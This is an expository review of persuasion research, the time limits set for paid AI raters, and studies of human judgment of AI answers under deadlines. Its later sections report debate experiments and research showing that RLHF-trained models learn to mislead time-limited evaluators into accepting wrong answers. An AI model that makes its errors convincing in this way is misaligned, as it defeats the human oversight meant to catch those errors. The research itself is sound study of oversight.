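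All the students in these two experiments read the same letter, so the results concern only the influence of the source. In another experiment, with 174 students, Kruglanski and Thompson left out the information about expertise and used two one-sentence arguments followed by six longer ones. Students with little at stake responded to the quality of the short arguments (a gap of 1.27 points) but hardly at all to that of the long ones (0.08). For students with more at stake, the gap was 0.20 for the short arguments and 1.61 for the long ones. This experiment varied motivation, not capacity, but it shows that short arguments can influence people the way cues usually do. It also suggests that a distracted person might still notice a flaw that is apparent from a single sentence.

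Antonio Pierro, Kruglanski and colleagues argued in 2004 that cues and arguments in earlier experiments had differed not only in length but also in relevance, with the arguments usually more relevant to the question. When the researchers varied relevance separately, motivated people gave more weight to whichever information was more relevant, whether it was a cue or an argument. In 2005 the group reported experiments on the length and order of information, which again suggested that these features matter more than whether the information is about the source or the issue.

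### Replies from the two-route theorists

Petty, Wheeler and Bizer replied in 1999 that the elaboration likelihood model had never defined cues as facts about the source. According to the model, the same fact can be a cue in one setting and an argument in another. An attractive person in an advertisement for a beauty product is some evidence for the product, which may have contributed to the person's looks, but in an advertisement for a bank the same person would be only a cue. By this reasoning, students who study a page of someone's career history are scrutinizing evidence, so load should interfere.

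This is a fair reading of the model, but it makes the prediction about cues harder to test. If a fact counts as a cue only when people use it without much thought, then cues keep their influence under distraction almost by definition. To make a testable prediction, researchers have to say in advance which information is easy to use, which is largely what Kruglanski and Thompson recommend.

A defender of the two-route theories could also say that the expert's résumé led attentive students to read the letter's arguments more generously. Whittaker's letter mixed four fairly weak arguments with two strong ones, and earlier work had found that a source can affect how people judge such a mixture. Kruglanski and Thompson checked this by coding the thoughts students listed. Thoughts about the exams in general, together with new arguments the students came up with, explained the résumé's effect, but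 thoughts about the letter's arguments did not.

Kruglanski and Thompson count this against the two-route theories, which they say measure careful processing by thoughts about the message's arguments. But Petty and Cacioppo include searching memory for relevant information in elaboration, so a student who invents a new argument seems to be thinking carefully in their sense. For the short summary, thoughts about the letter's arguments did explain the expert's advantage, as the two-route theories would predict.

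Kruglanski and Thompson accept that the two-route theories work well when a brief cue comes before longer arguments, but they doubt that information always arrives that way outside the laboratory. In a trial, for example, lawyers may argue at length about an expert witness's credentials before the witness makes a couple of short points. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, a distracted juror could follow the witness's points but lose track of the argument about credentials.

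### Repeated statements under a deadline

People tend to believe statements they have seen or heard before, which psychologists call the truth effect. A common explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. Using this cue takes almost no effort, so people should rely on it more when they have no time to think. In 2021, psychologists at the University of Mannheim published three experiments, none of which supported this prediction.

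In the first, 70 students read 80 obscure trivia statements, such as that a wombat takes 14 days to digest a meal, and guessed whether a man or a woman had written each one. After five minutes on another task, they judged the truth of 80 statements, half of which they had already seen. Each statement appeared for three seconds before they could answer. One group then had 650 milliseconds to respond and took an average of 346. The other had unlimited time and instructions to think carefully, and took an average of 2,327 milliseconds.

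Students called 61% of the repeated statements true, compared with 51% of the new ones. Time pressure did not change the size of this effect (*p* = .843). Students with a deadline called 62.2% of the repeated statements true, compared with 60.7% for those without one.

These students knew so little about the subjects that, even with extra time, they may have had nothing better than familiarity to go on. The second experiment therefore included easy statements as well as difficult ones. Its 149 students heard the statements through headphones so that they could not gain time by reading faster, and the deadline was one second. The third experiment, with 98 students, paraphrased the repeated statements so that nobody could recognize one from its first few words. It also based each student's deadline on that student's own earlier response times, and the deadlines averaged 783 milliseconds.

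Repetition raised the share of statements that students called true from 52% to 57% in the second experiment and from 48% to 59% in the third. Time pressure did not reliably alter this "truth effect" in either experiment, even for easy statements. Across all three experiments, the effect was slightly smaller with time pressure (0.45 standard deviations) than without it (0.54). The data were about 16 times more likely if time pressure made no difference than if it strengthened the effect.

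This is good evidence against a general rule that people in a hurry rely more on any cue they have. It is less informative about arguments that take time to work through. In the second and third experiments, students with a deadline were no worse than the others at telling true statements from false ones, probably because people can recall a familiar fact in well under a second. Their knowledge influenced their judgments as much as it would have without a deadline, so they had no particular need to rely on a cue instead.

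A second task may have a different effect from a deadline. In 2016 Garcia-Marques and colleagues had some people judge repeated and new statements while remembering eight letters. Repetition raised truth ratings by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale among people who were told to judge carefully and had no letters to remember, and by about 1.4 points among people who were told to judge by intuition while remembering the letters. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of capacity from that of motivation.

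### When cues gain influence

People who already have an opinion may have little need for a cue. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) pooled 53 data sets from about 4,500 people to compare messages from more and less credible sources. The table shows how much more persuasive the more credible source was, in standard deviations.

| | Little or moderate knowledge | Much knowledge |
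|---|---|---|
| No earlier opinion | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Earlier opinion | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Knowledge made a reliable difference only among people with no earlier opinion. Credibility had its largest effect on people who had neither an earlier opinion nor much knowledge, but even in this group the effect later fell from 0.75 to 0.35. Across the full data, the later measurement came an average of about two weeks after the first.

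Kumkale and colleagues mostly inferred what people knew and thought from the topic of each message. They did not compare distracted people with attentive ones, and lack of knowledge may not have the same effect as lack of attention. One experiment in their analysis, by Johnson and Watkins (1971), gave some people more opportunity to think by repeating the message five times. The credible source's immediate advantage was 1.38 standard deviations with repetition and 1.62 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of 19.

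The evidence for a shift to cues is therefore strongest when the cue is easy to use and people have neither an opinion of their own nor a good grasp of the arguments. The readers who relied on an inventor's expertise in Ratneshwar and Chaiken's studies were new to the product and understood little about it. Kiesler and Mathog's experiment suggests that distraction can also shift judgment toward cues. Mood had more influence on Albarracin and Wyer's distracted readers, even though they had taken in the newsletter's claims.

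Distraction can weaken a cue that takes work to extract, as with Whittaker's résumé. A time limit may not much change the influence of a cue scattered through the message, such as the hesitations in the scanner transcript. The tuition experiments support only the conclusion that students became less able to tell strong arguments from weak ones, and the students probably had opinions about higher fees before they heard the arguments. A distracted person reading about an unfamiliar medicine, with a doctor's name at the top of the page, is more likely to rely on the name.

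## How much time paid raters of AI outputs get for each item

Some paid raters of AI outputs get as little as three minutes per item, while others get twenty. What happens when they run over also determines whether a rater who suspects a mistake has time to look into it.

AI companies hire many of their raters through contractors such as Telus, Appen and GlobalLogic, and some contractors use smaller staffing firms. This makes it hard to tell who decides how long a task should take. Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg, in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, that Google says its suppliers determine workers' hours, tasks and pay. But a worker at Digitive, a staffing firm that supplies GlobalLogic, recalled a meeting where the person in charge of rating projects for Google told staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the project was not yet theirs. The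 account appears in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. If it is accurate, competition for Google's business can shorten the time for each task even if Google never sets a limit.

### Cut-offs, pay caps and targets

Contractors enforce time limits in different ways, and extra checking costs the rater something different in each case.

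| Kind of limit | What happens when time runs out | What the rater risks by checking further |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off | The task expires or goes to someone else | All the pay for that task |
| Cap on pay | The rater can finish, but earns nothing for the extra minutes | A lower hourly wage |
| Target | The rater can finish on full pay, but with a worse speed record | Future work |

A former worker for Outlier, an AI training platform, said some projects had strict time limits. If a worker exceeded a one-hour limit, the task expired and the worker earned nothing for that hour. *digital boss* (Salomons, 2026) describes software that passed a task to another worker once the expected time was up. Salomons, who reviewed AI outputs among other tasks, had previously managed government staff and told them to double and triple check their work, but the timers made that impossible in this job.

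A Telus worker who checked YouTube videos for rule violations reported being paid for only five minutes per video, even though a video might last three hours. At Telus's top reported rate of $14 an hour, spending ten minutes on a video would reduce the worker's pay to $7 an hour. The worker seemed unsure exactly how the rule worked, but workers who believe that extra minutes are unpaid have a reason to hurry even if they are wrong.

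Contractors often set targets as an average estimated time (AET) for each type of task. In principle, an average is more forgiving than a cut-off, because a rater with a five-minute AET could spend eight minutes on a difficult answer and make up the time by spending two on an easy one. This works only if there are enough easy answers and the contractor looks at averages rather than single tasks. Another Digitive worker said that people often couldn't tell whether an AET was realistic until they were halfway through a task, and didn't know how their speed compared with their colleagues'.

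Contractors also measure quality, which limits how far raters can sacrifice accuracy for speed. A GlobalLogic worker said raters had to reach 97% accuracy, and a Telus worker described weekly quality-control tasks. But only 14% of the workers in the union's survey found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A rater who doesn't know whether speed or accuracy counts for more may well favour speed, since the timer is always visible and most mistakes go unnoticed.

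Raters may also hide some of the time they spend on a task. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers for a feature in The Verge, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). One of them, a television writer called Chris, worked for Mercor, a company that sells AI training data. Mercor timed him to the second with a program called Insightful. He switched it off while he read the instructions, so that he would seem faster, and kept working without pay if he went over the limit. This protects the quality of the work at the worker's expense, but a manager who used the company's records, which omit this time, to set the next limit would underestimate how long the task takes.

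Some raters hurry even without a time limit on each item. Another Mercor worker, Katya, assessed how well chatbots followed instructions in conversations with real users. Tasks arrived in small batches, and a progress bar showed how few were left. Workers raced to complete as many as they could before others took them.

### A survey of data workers

The best available figures on AETs come from the union's survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results that September.

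Sixty-nine percent of those surveyed had to meet AETs, and more than half of this group felt the times were often too short to complete a task accurately. If everyone answered the question, that is at least 56 people, or just over a third of the whole sample. More than 60% skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the AET was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity don't specify whether these last two figures cover everyone or only workers with AETs.

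Skipping a task may lead to a better final rating than a hurried guess would, if the task then goes to someone with more time or knowledge. However, the survey did not cover what happened to skipped tasks, and the next worker may have had the same AET.

The way the survey recruited respondents probably inflated these percentages. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. The introduction to their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* said the results would inform policy ideas and support organizations trying to build worker power. Workers with complaints had more reason to spend ten minutes on such a form than workers who were content. Some bias may also have lowered the percentages, since confidentiality agreements could have discouraged people from answering, and anyone who had already quit because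 of the time limits would have been harder to reach.

The sample also included content moderators, writers and people who rate search results, so we cannot infer from the percentages what share of AI raters have too little time. The percentages reflect only what workers thought of their deadlines, and a rater who feels rushed may still judge correctly. The respondents worked for 28 contractors, however, so AETs are not peculiar to one employer.

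The survey did not report how many minutes a typical AET allows, but some workers gave examples. One Digitive worker checked facts all day, with five minutes for each task. The former Outlier worker recalled projects that averaged five minutes per task, in which some tasks required reading an essay-length text, grading it and writing feedback.

### Google's raters

Alba saw documents that gave Google's raters as little as three minutes to audit an answer, the shortest limit on record for this kind of work. Six contract workers told Alba that their tasks had grown in number and complexity as Google tried to catch up with OpenAI. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, had written to Congress that the pace could make Google's chatbot "dangerous", and said that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this.

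Three minutes was the minimum, and Alba does not say how common it was or how long the answers were. Under Google's guidelines, raters were to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not need to check facts rigorously when rating helpfulness. One example answer in the guidelines gave the wrong release year for a Michael Jackson film, which was classed as a minor error. Three minutes may be enough to check a fact like that. But another example concerned evidence about the right dose of a blood-pressure drug, where a wrong number could do much more harm.

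The Guardian reported similar complaints in September 2025. One rater told the newspaper that she had to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, according to Tangermann in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. She imagined someone newly diagnosed sitting in a car and looking up the text she was editing.

Raters at GlobalLogic also lost one way to avoid questions they could not answer quickly. Until late 2024, they could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) summarizes a TechCrunch report that new instructions told them to stop skipping such prompts, rate the parts they understood, and note their lack of knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's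 AI answers* reports that raters could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

Unfamiliar subjects take longer to check, so this rule probably made any fixed time limit harder to meet. A rater who knows no chemistry would have to look up terms that a chemist already knows. Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, said managers told workers to ask Gemini, Google's own AI model, about anything they didn't know instead of spending an hour on research. If Gemini makes the same mistake as the answer under review, this check will confirm it.

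Google has replied in much the same way to all these reports. It says that raters assess style and format as well as content, and that their ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms. In 2023 it added that some workers who worried about accuracy might have been rating tone or presentation instead. This is a fair point about individual tasks, because a rater can judge the layout of an answer about chemotherapy without knowing whether the treatment is right.

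The reply is less reassuring about hurried ratings in general. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google through Telus, compares two versions of the search algorithm side by side. Ratings like Gill's can influence which version the public gets without directly altering either one. Google also told Alba that it used a sliding scale to get more precise feedback "to improve these models", so the ratings affect its products, even if only indirectly.

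### What reading leaves for checking

A time limit has to cover reading as well as evaluation. Suppose a rater has to compare two answers of 500 words each. The time left for checking is:

minutes left = time budget − (words to read ÷ words read per minute)

Adults typically read English non-fiction silently at about 240 words a minute. At that speed, the two answers take about 4.2 minutes to read (1,000 ÷ 240). The table shows the minutes left at this speed, at a slower one and at a faster one.

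| Time budget | 200 words a minute | 240 words a minute | 300 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10.0 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| 5 minutes | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 minutes | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.3 |

With 15 minutes per item, the average reader has almost 11 minutes left after reading to look things up, reread a doubtful passage and compare the answers. Cutting the limit to five minutes leaves only 50 seconds for this checking, a 92% reduction, because the reading takes just as long.

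None of these readers can finish both answers in three minutes. Someone who reads 240 words a minute and starts with the first answer will get less than halfway through the second. That rater must either skim or compare all of the first answer with only the beginning of the second. Similarly, the students who had 20 seconds seem to have read only the beginning of the scanner transcript.

The calculation leaves out the time spent reading the prompt and instructions and writing any feedback. But raters start judging while they read. They may notice a contradiction or an absurd claim, and a rater who knows the subject may not need to look anything up. The minutes left after reading matter most for errors that are not apparent from the text, such as a plausible but false date or a source that does not support the claim.

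Length also makes a great difference. Two answers of 150 words each take 75 seconds to read, which leaves 105 seconds of a three-minute limit. A limit that is adequate for short factual answers can therefore be impossible for long reports, and a single AET for both would put most of the time pressure on raters of the long reports.

### How long raters take in research projects

The large AI companies do not seem to publish how long their raters spend on each comparison, but some research groups do. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people compared two long answers to deliberately difficult questions. They took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to choose the better answer, and 455 seconds when they also had to mark passages they liked or disliked. Marking added only 36 seconds, so most of the time probably went on reading and comparing.

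Raters in another project were much faster. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In each, 21 evaluators judged 100 items, taking an average of 56 or 57 seconds per item. Explaining a judgment aloud afterwards took them another four and a half to five minutes. The judging times are short partly because the researchers removed idle pauses longer than 30 seconds to exclude breaks, which may also have excluded some silent reading.

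These figures measure how long people took, which may differ from how long they needed. Still, a five-minute limit would have given the evaluators in the second project more time than they used for their judgments, but would have cut two minutes from the seven that people took to compare the long answers in the first project.

Experts can get considerably more time. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal work by AI models and encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. But the recorded time exceeded 30 minutes in 56 cases, and the researchers excluded those records only when they added up the hours.

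Cost helps explain the difference. *JudgmentBench* values the time of most of its lawyers at $125 an hour, so a 20-minute evaluation costs about $42. Five minutes of work at the union survey's median wage of $15 an hour costs $1.25, before the contractor's charges. A developer that needs many comparisons could buy more than 30 of the cheaper ones for the price of one lawyer's evaluation.

### Human judgments in 2026

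AI developers still pay for a lot of human judgment. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that agencies manage more than 10,000 contractors on training work for OpenAI. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it had hired 30,000 contractors the previous year. A labour organizer quoted in The Nation (2025) estimated that as many as 12,000 people do AI work for Google through seven to ten contracting companies. These figures don't show how many of the workers rate outputs, or how much they contribute to a finished model.

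According to Dzieza, AI companies worried that ratings had taught chatbots to sound clever without making them reliable enough to be useful, so they now pay professionals to write rubrics (detailed lists of what a good answer must contain) and to grade answers against them. A rubric could make a hurried rater's job easier by listing what to look for. But if it omits something important, everyone who grades with it may miss the same flaw.

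People doing more skilled work also face time pressure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that some experts earn $150 an hour or more, but in insecure jobs. Almost all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, the requirements grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. A retail expert who wrote requests designed to defeat AI models had her time for each task cut from 8 hours to 5, and then to 3.5. She turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots how to write the requests, which the data companies strictly forbid. She was writing requests rather than rating outputs, but a rater short of time could also use a chatbot, and the rating would then not be a human judgment.

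Some developers openly use AI in this work. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), researchers had people verify some of the examples in a dataset for training reward models, and used those to guide an AI model that labelled others. People have fewer judgments to make this way, so a developer could give them longer for each one. Haste also becomes more harmful, because the AI model may repeat a rater's mistake in many labels that nobody checks.

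## How well people judge AI answers under a time limit

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned raters of chatbot answers to different time limits. A simple version would give some raters three minutes per answer and others fifteen, then compare how many errors each group missed. For now, the evidence comes from experiments that varied time but asked for other kinds of judgment, and from experiments on AI answers that gave everyone the same limit.

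Time limits differ between studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave people 20 minutes to search online while checking an AI's answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) gave people 10 minutes to decide whether a court case met a list of requirements, with or without an AI assistant. When time ran out, the software marked any requirement they had not reached as satisfied, just as if they had found no fault with it.

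### Experiments that varied the time

The closest experiment to a direct test used news headlines. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent 110 people three headlines a day on their phones for two weeks. GPT-4 had rewritten some of the headlines to make them false. People had either seven seconds or as long as they liked to read each headline, decided at random. They then rated its accuracy from 1 to 5 with no time limit.

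People with unlimited reading time rated true headlines 1.09 points higher than false ones. The seven-second limit reduced this difference by about a quarter, to 0.82 points. Hurried readers found false headlines more believable, but their ratings of true headlines did not reliably change. Bago, Rand and Pennycook had found the same pattern with a deadline and a memory task. In this study, people could think for as long as they liked after the headline disappeared, but this did not fully make up for the lost reading time.

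*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 400 people did a more demanding task than rating headlines, with either sufficient or insufficient time. Those with sufficient time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of information. But in that group, people who could use a chatbot throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without one. The chatbot users may have relied on it instead of judging the sources themselves.

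Two other experiments tested whether people follow an AI's advice more when they are hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. They moved about 48% of the way towards the AI's estimate without time pressure and 54% with it. For someone who first said 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60%, time pressure would raise the revised estimate from about 50% to 51%. The increase was statistically reliable, but it would rarely change a diagnosis.

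Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photos were of the same person. Participants then saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and could change their answer. The system improved their accuracy most at the 2-second limit. Following the system made sense, because participants knew it was right 92.3% of the time. When it was wrong, it made them less accurate at every time limit. But each limit included only two wrong verdicts, too few to show whether having less time made the system's errors harder to catch.

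Relying on a system that is usually right can be a good way to save time in a hospital or at a border, but not when rating AI outputs, because the rater's task is to check the AI's answer.

Some of the harm from time limits probably comes from poor comprehension. In *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, 39 people read texts for 30, 60 or 90 seconds and then answered multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy rose from 59% with 30 seconds to 83% with 90. With the longer limit they read only a little more slowly, at 166 words a minute instead of 191, but they looked back at earlier text nearly twice as often. A short time limit may likewise leave raters no time to reread an AI answer.

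### Load and fatigue

There is even less evidence on distraction. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) found that people distinguished real voices from AI clones 68% of the time when they did nothing else and 66% of the time when they also did a memory task. The memory task made their accuracy on cloned voices more uneven, with some people apparently coping much worse than others. But recognizing a fake voice does not require weighing reasons, so the small average effect may not apply to arguments.

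Raters who judge items all day may also get tired. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people judged whether pieces of news were fake and whether an AI had written them. Their accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% on the first ten items to 60.9% on items 21 to 30, while their accuracy at spotting AI authorship stayed near 56%. This could mean judging content is more tiring than guessing who wrote it. However, the analysis pooled everyone's answers without accounting for dropouts, so the people who judged the later items may have differed from those who judged the earlier ones.

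Raters do not always speed up as they tire. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that annotators who compared 60 pairs of stories kept a steady pace throughout. The fastest took a median of 108 seconds to read two stories of roughly 500 words each and rate them on six qualities. Reading 1,000 words in that time would require a speed of 556 words a minute, more than twice the typical adult's. This annotator probably skimmed from the beginning, which a steady pace would not reveal.

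None of these experiments tested whether a time limit makes people rely more on an answer's length, confidence or fluency. The persuasion research suggests that hurried raters will favour long or confident answers, but that prediction remains untested on AI outputs.

### Questions that defeat a 45-second reader

Much of the research on how people judge AI answers in limited time uses the same set of reading questions. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average roughly 3,900 words. They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so they had five people try each one, with 40 seconds to search the text and 5 more to choose one of four options. A question counted as hard if most of the five got it wrong and people with no time limit had agreed on an answer. Half the questions met this standard.

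Pang and colleagues then gave a sample of the questions to new readers without a time limit. The majority answer among three readers was right for 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones, so people can answer many of these questions correctly if they have time to read the text. The large gap between timed and untimed readers isn't due to time alone, because questions were classed as hard when timed readers did badly on them. Some got into the hard set by bad luck, since half the questions would still have counted as hard if every timed reader had an even chance on every question. A majority of three is also usually more accurate than one reader alone.

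The untimed readers still averaged only three minutes or less per question. They took 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage and answer all 20 questions about it. Reading the passage took much of that time, but they had to read it only once. A company could likewise give a rater several answers about one document, so that the rater could read the whole document without spending more time per answer on average.

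*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used these questions to test a proposal called debate. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. Supporters hope that each system will expose the other's mistakes, so that people can judge answers they could not check alone. The study used professional writers in place of the AI systems. One wrote an argument for the right answer and another for a wrong one, each with supporting quotations from the passage.

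The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the material and choose between the two answers. They did better with the quotations than with the passage alone, but adding the arguments did not help further. In a pilot, Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, but the choice of limit made almost no difference, and people were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90.

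This pilot is the closest anyone has come to varying the time limit for a debate-style judgment. Time appeared to make little difference, but even the longest limit, 120 seconds, was only enough for an average reader to read about 480 words of the passage. Practice may also have affected the results, because different rounds had different limits.

Most judges in the main experiment did not use the full 90 seconds. The median judge who saw the arguments answered after 57 seconds. Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so someone who was right 65% of the time would make about $16 an hour by taking 90 seconds per question and about $26 by taking 57. A longer limit would not have removed this incentive to hurry. Judges who spent more time were no more accurate on average.

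A second experiment, reported by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counterarguments and gave judges much more time, five minutes per judgment. The researchers set the limit after seeing how long good judges took in an untimed pilot, and kept only the better half of their 32 judges. Judges who saw the arguments and counterarguments were right 72.2% of the time, and those who saw only the passage and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Paying judges to abstain when unsure made them more cautious but did not make the arguments useful.

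Later studies were more favourable to debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023), people debated over several rounds before a judge who could not read the passage. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), the debaters were AI models, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. Judges in the second study had no time limit, but both studies also differed from earlier work in the debaters, the number of rounds and what the judges could read, so it is unclear how much the extra time helped.

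More recent studies often replace the human judge with another AI model, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). These experiments are cheaper, but they cannot measure how well people would judge answers in a hurry.

### Three minutes with a model trained on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used the QuALITY questions to test whether training a model to win human approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. Their 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another 10 evaluators, all students with programming experience, had 10 minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests on it.

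Evaluators judged outputs each model produced before and after training, without knowing which version an output came from. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. The table shows how often evaluators were wrong overall and how often they accepted a wrong output.

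| | Errors before training | Errors after | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after the models were trained, although the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. In the first reading condition, evaluators did worse than chance. Most of them became less accurate, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Wen and colleagues had also dismissed the least accurate evaluators before the experiment began, so a less carefully chosen group might have done worse.

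Reduced effort does not explain why evaluators made more errors when judging the trained models. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and ran slightly more tests.

Haste among the people who supplied the training data does not fully explain the rise in evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs either. The training judgments of similar arguments came from Khan's evaluators, who had no time limit. The programming model learned from an automatic reward for passing the two simplest tests of each program, which Wen and colleagues chose because it resembled how their evaluators checked code. When they instead rewarded models only for being correct, evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. A model may therefore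 learn to make its errors convincing even when raters have plenty of time, if they still miss some of those errors.

The experiment cannot show whether the evaluators would have caught the errors with more time, because they all had the same three-minute limit. An average adult can read about 720 words in three minutes, less than a fifth of a typical QuALITY passage, so most evaluators must have searched for relevant parts instead of reading everything. The table below gives the measured error rates for the first reading condition and two invented results for evaluators with half an hour.

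| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes (measured) | 43% | 59% |
| Thirty minutes, if lack of time was the main problem | 12% | 14% |
| Thirty minutes, if the model's arguments were the main problem | 36% | 52% |

In one hypothetical case, the trained model's mistakes take longer to find, but people eventually find most of them, so longer time limits would remove almost all the harm done by training. In another, people read the whole passage and still believe the argument, so longer limits would help only a little. The measured results fit both cases equally well. Researchers could distinguish them by randomly giving evaluators a limit of either three or thirty minutes and having both groups judge answers from both versions of the model.

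### Slow raters and fast raters

Comparing raters who choose to work slowly with raters who choose to work fast is a poor substitute for an experiment that assigns time limits, because the groups may also differ in skill or method. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), raters from an annual machine translation competition spent a median of 34 seconds on each segment of text and found 0.65 errors. A second group, which had stronger qualifications and used the same procedure, spent about two and a half minutes and found 3.34. A third group, which used a more thorough procedure, spent over six minutes and found 4.66.

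The second group took more than four times as long as the first and found five times as many errors. But qualified raters may take longer because they see more errors and need time to mark each one. If so, the first group would not have found as many errors even with two and a half minutes. The number of errors found is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a zealous rater can mark things that are not errors.

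Taking a very long time to rate an answer can be a bad sign. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), raters took about 150 seconds on average to score a language model's response. When two raters disagreed by a lot, often one of them had given several responses the same score very quickly, or had taken more than 1,000 seconds and perhaps stopped paying attention.

People may also use extra time to convince themselves that an answer is right. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow an AI's wrong recommendations more often. That tendency was uncertain, and the stakes may have affected people in ways other than slowing them down. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that raters who take longer are always looking for mistakes.

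### Errors that remain without a time limit

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) reports that people evaluating a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. It cites an OpenAI study, *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022), for this finding.

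Saunders and colleagues found that people caught more flaws in summaries when they were given AI-written criticisms. Some of the flaws had arisen naturally, and others were in summaries that people had written to be misleading. The evaluators could read the passage that each summary described, so they had the information they needed, and they could recognize many of the flaws once the criticisms pointed them out. Their main difficulty was apparently noticing that there was something to check.

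The share of errors people miss depends heavily on how subtle the errors are, and deliberately misleading summaries are a hard test. Saunders and colleagues also did not compare evaluators with different time limits. Their study shows that people can miss errors even without a time limit, but the evaluators might have missed more under a short one. People with unlimited time can also stop early, as most of Parrish's judges did.

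People can miss simple errors too. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge a chatbot's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The answers were at most 150 words long, which takes less than 40 seconds to read. In seven of them, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning, so the conclusion no longer followed. Participants caught the error about 25% of the time in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. They accepted between 71% and 81% of the sound answers.

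Friedman and colleagues conclude that medium-length answers may be easiest to check. But only seven answers contained errors, two or three of each length, so differences between the questions could explain the pattern. The low overall detection rate is more convincing, because nobody needed special knowledge or outside information to see that an argument for "yes" had ended in "no".

Pointing people to a particular flaw can change their ratings, as it did in the summary study. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *SODA-EVAL*, asked five people to rate 100 chatbot replies, then showed them a list of problems that GPT-4 had found and let them revise their ratings. Most revisions were downward, and the raters agreed more closely afterward. The raters had probably overlooked some real problems, but some may have deferred to GPT-4, since in a separate check people judged that only 86% of the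 problems it reported were genuine.

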